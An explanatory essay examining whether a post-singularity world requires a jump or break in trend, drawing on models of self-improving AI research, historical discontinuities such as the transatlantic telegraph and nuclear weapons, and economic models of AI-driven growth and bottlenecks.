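A smooth cause can also have an abrupt effect, as with the heated pan of water. If the stove supplies heat at a constant rate, a chart of the total heat supplied is a straight line. A chart of the water's temperature climbs to 100 degrees and then goes flat, which is a trend break. Any small portion of the water that turns to steam expands about 1,600-fold at the same temperature, which is close to a jump. The same process can therefore show no break, a trend break or something like a jump, depending on which quantity we plot.

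Thresholds in human affairs often come from rules and comparisons. Suppose a hospital will let an AI system read scans without a doctor once it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 scans. The system makes one in 100 today and halves its error rate every year, so it reaches one in 800 after three years and one in 1,600 after four. In the fourth year, the hospital goes from letting the system read no scans alone to letting it read all of them, though the error rate only halved, as it did every year. Anyone who knew the rule and the trend could have predicted the year.

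An even simpler case, which Sandberg calls a linear takeover, needs no acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year and eventually passes it. Because people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it, the machines would seem to make no progress for a long time and then to shoot ahead.

An abrupt effect is a break of a kind, which could support the view that a post-singularity world needs one, but society rarely has a single threshold. If a thousand hospitals each set a different limit, the share of scans that AI systems read on their own will rise along a smooth curve, even though every hospital switches overnight. Similarly, each bit of water in a boiling pan turns to steam abruptly, but a pan that took ten minutes to heat from 20 degrees to boiling will take more than an hour to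 boil dry. Thresholds could therefore let steady progress transform a society with or without a break in the society as a whole.

### When self-improving AI would grow hyperbolically

Models of self-improving AI often build on an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on two opposing forces. More researchers produce more ideas, though with some duplication. And each idea makes the next one harder to find. Ord writes the equation as

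dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ (at most 1) allows for duplication, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth is slower than exponential.

AI changes this because it can do the research itself. If A is the efficiency of AI software and the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run. L now rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when this exponent is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r, so growth is hyperbolic when r exceeds 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same kind of cut-off at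 1 in a model that counts gains in capability as well as efficiency. Above 1, technology reaches infinity in finite time, at 1 the growth rate settles at a constant, and below 1 the growth rate falls.

The next table works out three cases, assuming no duplication (λ = 1) and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold rise | Reaches infinity? |
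|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57 months | 25 years | No |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | No |
| 1.25 | 3.4 months | 6 years | Yes, after about 8 years |

Whether r is above 1 determines whether the formula reaches infinity, and it greatly affects how fast software improves. But in all three rows, software becomes a thousand times more efficient without a jump. We cannot tell from r whether that would be enough to transform a civilization.

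*Rebooting the singularity* uses a model of this family to work out when strong growth is likely. By default, it assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, which is hardware multiplied by software efficiency. It takes its values of r from estimates by Erdil and colleagues for several areas of software. One of these has a 90 percent range from 0.82 to 2.42, so r could be on either side of the cut-off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly treats this evidence as inconclusive but considers hyperbolic growth in software plausible enough to prepare for.

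Ord thinks that such models make infinity look too easy to reach, because they treat the feedback as continuous. An AI system has to build a successor before the successor can help, and Ord calls the time this takes a generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even one second, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. An endless series of generations lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on fits within one year, but a series lasting a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on shrinks too slowly to fit within any finite period. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that bigger improvements do not guarantee shorter generations.

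A mathematical singularity does not require a jump in ability. The perfectly smooth version of Ord's model produces a singularity easily, but a singularity is hard to get in his more realistic model, where ability jumps with each new system.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) draws the same distinction. If ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow every exponential but always remain finite. Ord considers a limited version of this fairly plausible. Growth would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI took over more of the research, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could fall no further, and finally level off. He adds that a tenfold speed-up would deliver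 a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

### Whether the growth would last

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity, including that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the time between catches grows from minutes to weeks. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because more labour and capital made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

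Bostrom argued that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, so more intelligent designers would double it faster. *Summary* gives Thorstad's reply that the effort was not constant. He seems to be right, which removes one argument for an explosion.

The finding that ideas are getting harder to find does not settle whether an explosion is possible, because β in the equation already represents that effect. The semiconductor figures even lend some support to the case for an explosion. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed to sustain it rose by a factor of roughly eighteen. If each doubling of capacity had also doubled the supply of researchers, the supply would have far exceeded the need. However, chip research also needs factories and equipment, which do not multiply when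 software does.

The disagreement is therefore about whether more computing yields more research. A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that identical copies of an AI system are not like new employees, who bring their own training and ideas. Davidson's co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer whom a laboratory could copy at will. Her copies could retrain and think of new things, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader granted that a few copies might increase output in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points seem fair, and they suggest that the answer depends on how different the copies can become.

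Sceptics can also point to work by Thompson and colleagues, cited in *Summary*, which found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Felten had also used chess as evidence, since ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. When they rise steadily, the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially, so the same results can be described as linear or exponential progress. Evidence of how much sooner a better system finishes the next round of research would be more useful than ratings.

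Even people who expect very fast growth expect it to end. Leibo and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since friction usually turns such curves into S-curves long before they approach infinity. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, treats exponentials as the early part of S-curves. He applies this view to Kurzweil's "knee" and calculates that only about ten times the growth already achieved would remain from there. That figure depends on placing the knee where an S-curve starts to diverge from an exponential. A curve that has not yet started to diverge could have much more growth left, and its past shape is little evidence of how much.

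Walsh shows how ability could stay bounded even if a machine improved itself for ever. If the first redesign adds half of the original intelligence, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, the total never exceeds double the original. He considers runaway growth improbable for this and other reasons, and thinks the effects on society may be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predict. Yet he also wrote in 2016 that superhuman AI was probably just 30 or 40 years away, and that people should start planning for its effects on work and war.

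## What history shows about large changes and breaks in trend

### Steady growth in the United States

One smooth trend has already changed how a whole country lives. Economists usually estimate that income per person in the United States has grown by close to 2 percent a year since about 1870. Except during the Great Depression and the Second World War, income has stayed close enough to that path to look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

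Growth of exactly 2 percent a year multiplies income by 19.5 over 150 years. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), a paper for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a lower average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. That rate would multiply income by 12.5 over 150 years, or by 29 over the two centuries to 2020. At either rate, no single year stands out as the one in which Americans became rich.

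Someone in 1870 who extended the income trend to 2020 would have come reasonably close to actual income, but would have learned very little about how people would live. About half of American workers farmed in 1870, and fewer than 2% do today. Nobody had a telephone or an electric light at home, because Alexander Graham Bell did not patent the telephone until 1876 and Thomas Edison did not demonstrate a practical electric light until 1879. Travelling to London meant more than a week on a ship, and doctors had no antibiotics for infected wounds.

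This is strong evidence against the rule that continuing trends only bring more of the same. It is weaker evidence about a singularity, because twentyfold growth in income changed a great deal but left humans in control of their affairs. A visitor from 1870 would still recognize wages, elections and marriage.

A defender of the rule can reply that income is an average, and that a steady average may hide breaks in particular technologies. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) offers some support for this. It finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that the size of the gains stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, connects 1830 with the railroads and 1930 with the electrification of factories, but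 finds 1650 harder to explain. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again finds that productivity grows by constant amounts, and that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than constant percentage growth. Whether steady percentage growth counts as a break therefore depends on which pattern the analyst expects.

The reply is probably right that many technologies have broken some trend since 1870. But if a break in any technology is enough, almost every decade contains one, including decades in which daily life changed little. The claim that transformation needs a break is then true, but it doesn't help distinguish periods of transformation from other periods.

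### The industrial revolution as a break

A more serious objection is that steady American growth followed from an earlier break in trend. Until about 1800 most people in the world lived barely above subsistence, and then the industrial revolution changed how fast economies grew. Someone in 1870 could extrapolate from a trend of growth only because that trend had recently begun.

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats the industrial revolution as the arrival of a new kind of growth. He took estimates of total world output going back to 2 million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, and looked for a small number of exponential curves to fit them. In the simplest version, he adds the curves together, with each "mode" of production growing at its own constant rate from the beginning. The faster mode is too small to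 notice at first, and growth in total output speeds up when that mode overtakes the slower one.

Hanson prefers a version with an extra setting for each transition, which allows the old and new modes to compete or to help each other. It needs only three modes:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Date it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
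| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

A model of long periods of steady growth with rare changes of mode has an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single hyperbola, the type of curve that fitted world population until late in the twentieth century. On this evidence, the model describes the past better than one smooth acceleration does.

Most people place the industrial revolution around 1800, so the date in the last row looks odd. It follows from Hanson's finding that industry and farming complemented each other, which made the transition long and gradual. Farming had replaced hunting sharply because the two competed for land and labour. So industry arrives over centuries even in the model that treats it as a new mode. The model also implies that world output doubled about every 13 years early this century. By Roodman's figures, doubling took 19 years, from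 2000 to 2019, which is a reason not to take the 6.3-year figure literally.

If Hanson is right, the new growth mode was visible long before it dominated. He suggests it may have appeared in scientific activity. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Over the next two centuries, a chart of world output bends upward, while journals plotted on a logarithmic scale form a straight line.

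### The industrial revolution as a continuation

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for general readers, replaces the separate modes with a single rule. The larger the world economy is, the faster it grows in percentage terms, subject to random shocks. The shocks represent events like the Black Death and let him simulate thousands of alternative histories instead of drawing one curve. He fitted the rule to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his preferred fit, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

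The rule fits well, with actual history mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. On suitably stretched axes, world output follows a nearly straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become "gentle ripples on a long-term climb". Like the 1960 population formula, the rule eventually reaches infinity, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman does not expect that to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse.

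Fitting a curve to the whole period is a lenient test, however, because the industrial revolution helps determine the curve's shape. Roodman therefore also fitted the rule only to data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the rule to all the earlier data, and output was above the 90th percentile both times. Three such results in a row, he writes, strongly suggest that nineteenth-century growth "broke with the past". Since 1990, growth has instead been slower and steadier than the rule predicts.

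So Roodman's work supports both descriptions. The industrial revolution is part of one accelerating curve when viewed from 2019, but it would have been a trend break for a forecaster in 1700, even one who already expected acceleration.

A forecaster who expected steady growth would have done far worse. At the pace of Hanson's farming mode, world output would have grown by about 16 percent between 1820 and 2019. In Roodman's data, it grew almost a hundredfold, from 741 billion dollars to 73.6 trillion.

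The length of the period matters as much as the type of curve. Roodman's fitted model makes a takeoff nearly certain when the data start in 10,000 BC, but gives humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off when they start in 1 million BC. *The World Population Singularity* gives a similar example for population. A hyperbola drawn through the past 12,000 years captures the long acceleration, but close up, the most recent points lie above the curve and rise more steeply, which suggests that the industrial revolution increased growth beyond the long-term trend.

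Critics doubt that the long acceleration is a single process. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that estimates based on more recent data may not produce hyperbolic growth at all, and that such models probably overstate how much innovation drove growth before modern times. It says the industrial revolution could plausibly have been a "phase transition" instead. In the comments under the essay, one reader objected that the formula reaches infinity even if the growth rate rises less than in proportion to the size of the economy, so part of the dispute concerned the wrong number. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether a model with a few abrupt changes would fit better.

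Roodman argues that economists can easily explain why growth would accelerate, because a new idea can raise productivity everywhere at once and a richer world can pay for more research. They have no equally simple explanation for two centuries of nearly constant growth in income per person in the leading economies. Standard models produce constant growth because their designers assume it. Steady American growth might therefore be an anomaly compared with the previous 12,000 years, or just a pause in the acceleration.

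Whichever of these choices we make, the industrial revolution was a historical break but not a jump. It moved most people in the countries it reached out of farming and into wage work and cities, but world output passed through every level between its old value and its new one. The greatest economic transformation on record therefore shows that such a change doesn't require a jump, though it may still require a break in trend.

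### Measuring a break in years

To compare trend breaks across very different technologies, AI Impacts measures how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose that a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the break counts as 95 years of progress.

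AI Impacts illustrates the idea with chess programs, whose best rating rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* later dated what appears to be the same rise to 2008 and put it at four years' worth. Some of the rise came from faster hardware, because the Swedish association that compiles the ratings had moved some programs to faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

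Every such figure depends on the earlier rate, which the researchers choose by judgment. They normally assume progress is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. If progress speeds up sharply, they wait for a third point on the new path before treating it as the new trend. They also subtract elapsed time, so a century without progress followed by a sudden catch-up to the old trend doesn't count as a break.

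The assumed trend strongly affects how many breaks appear in ship sizes and how large they are. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships had eleven breaks of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 if the expected trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic. Assuming a hyperbolic trend also shrinks the break made by the *Great Eastern*, a gigantic civilian steamship of the 1850s, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The dispute over the industrial revolution is also about which trend to assume, but the ship case differs in that its hyperbola implied ships of infinite size in the late 1860s.

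Measuring breaks in years of earlier progress can also mislead, because a small step can equal many years when that progress was slow. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the world's tallest freestanding structure by about two metres, which counts as a break of more than 100 years. AI Impacts therefore separates "robust" breaks, which clearly depart from a well-established trend, from those where the earlier trend was too short or too irregular for the break to be very surprising.

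### The survey of technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies this measure to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. To find technologies that might have advanced abruptly, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They collected around ninety suggestions and kept the cases for which they could find data, so the areas are not a random sample.

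Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one break of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years. Twelve had a robust break of more than a hundred years. Because the team looked for trends with breaks, these shares are a loose upper limit on how common breaks are in technology generally. Even in this selection, large robust breaks accounted for only about 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend.

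Ten events caused all of the large robust breaks:

| Event | What it improved | Years of earlier progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
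| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

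Nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them changed the world. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while explosives had improved about fourfold over the previous thousand years. Missiles then cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

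The telegraph mattered too, but the size of its breaks in trend doesn't show when it began to matter. The 1858 cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The 1866 cable lasted, though its figure in the table is smaller.

Several of the others changed very little. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds, ran at a loss for years and ended up laying cable, including the 1866 telegraph line. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it carried a small payload and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. After Djoser, the Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

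The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress in one trend can cause a break in another. Planes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Years of improvement in speed then raised the record all at once. The flight was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner's crossing, though aviation had made no comparable leap that year.

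### Large changes without a break

The survey also includes technologies that changed a great deal without a clear break. The standard measure of telecommunications performance, which combines how much information a system carries and how far, shows no break of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. Total cable capacity across the Atlantic shows none between 1956 and 2018, a period that includes the rise of the internet.

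Printing is a less clear case. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the press and about every 43 years afterwards. The figures show production more than a century ahead of trend at that point, but they are fifty or a hundred years apart, and nearby centuries contain breaks of similar size. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, often considered a turning point in American history, was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin as after it.

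Penicillin seems an even better example, but the evidence covers only syphilis. American deaths from the disease fell steeply, but never jumped ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Penicillin's main advantage over the earlier drug was that it was much less terrible to take, and nobody has good figures for that. A study of infected wounds or pneumonia might have had a different result.

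Breaks were most common in what AI Impacts calls "features", which are measures other than the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship rather than the cost of moving goods. Features of products averaged 4.6 breaks per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. One possible reason is that a determined builder can double the size of the largest ship, but no single builder can double the efficiency of world shipping. If so, this would help explain how income per person could rise smoothly while individual records kept jumping.

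Of the 15 trends with at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, 14 had such a change at the same time as a break, which supports the view that breaks matter. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the link between breaks and rate changes a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a break is often the start of a faster period, though the *Great Eastern* and the pyramids show that faster progress doesn't always follow.

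### What the past can say about something new

The American income series and the transatlantic cables are enough to refute a general rule linking large changes to breaks in trend. They cannot show that a post-singularity world could arrive the same way, because in every past case people did the inventing and ran the institutions, and there is no record of what happens when they stop.

The AI Impacts survey also leaves out cases where a quantity rises from zero, because the first example of anything is an infinite improvement on none. Otherwise every new product would count, even the first scooter of a particular brand. Superintelligence would be a more important first, but its arrival might look like one of the excluded cases. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also show up in broader measures people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That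 seems right for abilities that replace something people already do, but less certain for abilities nobody has thought to measure.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that growth has sped up greatly over the course of history, even if nobody fully trusts the models that explain why. On this view, someone who doesn't know the cause should give some probability to another acceleration. The argument doesn't support any particular date or speed.

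Hanson calculated that if the next mode of growth is faster than industry by as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of a later version, he wrote of days instead of weeks, and said that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century. The original estimate was precise because three earlier ratios were close to one another, and one of those compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years.

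## What economic models say about superintelligence in an ordinary-looking world

Economists have modeled what would happen if machines took over much of the work people now do, and their estimates range from slightly faster growth to infinite income before 2060. If the low estimates are right, superintelligence could exist for decades in a world that looks much like today's.

### Fast minds in a slow world

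The philosopher Max More argued for something between those extremes in a 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay. He was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically or that it would change everything within days or weeks. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their usual pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

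Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that a few superfast minds would make little difference, and that millions of them working together on science and technology would bring swift improvements but no radical discontinuity.

More thought that even if superintelligence arrived in a jump, its effects on the world would be continuous. This is a good reason to doubt that a leap in AI is sufficient for a sudden transformation. But continuous change need not leave the world ordinary, and More expected progress to accelerate beyond anything people were used to. The exception he allowed was that physical change could come quickly if advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) arrived before superintelligence did.

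### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that developing a new battery takes 100 months, 90 of them for reasoning and paperwork and 10 for waiting on laboratory tests. If AI does the reasoning and paperwork instantly, the project takes 10 months. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instant and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

A share of 90 percent makes the project ten times as fast, and 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

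Slow steps in a project can make an enormous leap in ability hard to notice. An AI system that reasons a thousand times as fast as people would finish the battery in about 10.1 months. If it suddenly became a million times as fast as people, it would finish less than three days sooner.

But under the same formula, steady progress can have an enormous effect. If s rises by one percentage point a year, the step from 90 to 91 percent takes the project from 10 times its original speed to about 11 times. Eight years later, the step from 98 to 99 percent takes it from 50 times to 100 times. Although s rises at a constant rate, the project's speed follows a hyperbola that approaches infinity as s approaches 100 percent.

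More's argument is therefore strongest while a sizeable part of the work still involves waiting. It weakens as that part shrinks, even at a steady pace. It also depends on the slow steps staying slow, although better reasoning can sometimes replace ten experiments with one.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the most important slow steps lie outside AI. They argued this in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and again that September in a newsletter of the same name. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, people and firms choose to use the products, and organizations, laws and habits change to fit them. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the wide gap between the first two stages, because a model's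 test score does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that AI's impacts will be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". When the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, asked what 2027 would look like, the newsletter's answer was "Pretty much like the world in 2025." It points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on any given day.

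"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and expects profound effects. It says that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. It is not describing a world with superintelligence, which it considers incoherent or impossible depending on the definition. Its central claim is that AI cannot remove the outside limits by improving its own design. A footnote concedes that the paper is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That is a large concession, because an AI system that could redesign itself might also be able to do much of the work of adoption, such as rewriting a hospital's software and training its staff, though it could not pass the laws that let the hospital use it.

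Some critics accept the slow pace but reject the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that impacts may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the stronger point. It reads Narayanan as saying that AI will develop over a few decades into something very much like AGI, able to substitute for people in much of what they do. Such a world would be highly abnormal however slowly it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to describe what comes after their own scenario, so their case is about how fast the change happens and leaves open how large it will eventually be.

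### Weak links

Economists often call bottlenecks "weak links". The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses it to explain why the enormous growth in computing power has not raised people's productivity to match, since somebody still has to decide what the computer should work on. Research has weak links too. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes an earlier paper in which Aghion, Jones and Jones say that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

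Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

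(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, this is the battery formula again. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the gains much smaller.

| Share of the economy made instant | Multiple of old output, σ = 0.5 | Multiple of old output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Infinitely productive software would therefore raise American GDP by about 2 percent if σ is one half, and by less if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, and count this as a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 18 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, with a gain of 19 percent.

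If machines became infinitely good at all desk work overnight, the country would get only as rich as eight or nine years of 2 percent growth would have made it anyway. This is the best support economics offers for superintelligence in an ordinary-looking world.

However, the result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple. The calculation also keeps the resources devoted to other tasks fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do not go on to build houses or look after patients. If everything AI freed could move to the remaining tasks without loss, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ), and the gain with σ at 0.3 would be almost 80 percent.

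GDP is also a poor measure of whether life looks the same. If output were only 18 percent higher but no office worker had anything left to do, few people would call life ordinary. Health might also change more than income. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which might matter more than faster growth.

Jones and Tonetti also model how growth would change if automation spread to more tasks, including research. More automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, a feedback they call a flywheel. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they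 have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Even in the fast version, growth speeds up smoothly as the weak links disappear and explodes only once the last of them are gone. In one variant of the slow version, AI eventually automates everything and growth explodes, while in another, people always have to perform 3 percent of tasks and growth sinks towards 0.5 percent a year. The growth rates in these two variants are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

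The slow version depends on a fragile estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much of each industry's work machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

Optimists about growth object more to what the model leaves out than to its arithmetic. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that innovation in the model improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to direct it at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow quickly, though the essay acknowledges that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. In *Weak links and limits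 to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

### Models of explosive growth

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, which in this literature usually means more than 30 percent a year. They found such growth plausible if AI could replace human labour across most of the economy, but thought nobody should be very confident about it.

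*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains the main mechanism. A richer economy can build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more people, so a shortage of workers limits its growth. If AI can do the work, the economy can build its own workers and repeatedly use part of their output to build more. Growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Even without that advantage, the AI workforce might multiply fast enough to bring growth above 30 percent.

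*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, includes this loop. Investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI perform more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the model, growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year.

Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how early the acceleration began. On the model's default settings, growth could pass 20 percent a year when AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks, though passing 30 percent a year required automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain how far automation could go, AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian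 economies grew at their twentieth-century peak.

The two models differ mainly in these assumptions:

| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | About 0.6 |
| Can AI eventually do every task? | Yes or no, depending on the variant | Yes |
| What limits the supply of machine labour | How fast machines have improved in the past | How much computing power investors pay for |
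| Technical progress outside AI | Included | Left out |

The elasticity in the first row strongly affects the estimated gain. Epoch AI's default setting for how tasks substitute for one another is −0.65 on a different scale, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, that value would raise the gain from automating all cognitive work from 18 percent to about 87 percent. But the difference in elasticity is probably not the main source of the disagreement, since Potlogea and Ho found that even much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent very fast growth in their model.

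The more important assumptions concern physical work. In GATE, software can replace a plumber or a nurse as completely as a translator, without a robot. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that failing to distinguish cognitive from manual tasks is likely to matter, because AI has advanced more slowly in the physical world. The model also leaves out regulations that reserve some jobs, such as judge and lawyer, for people.

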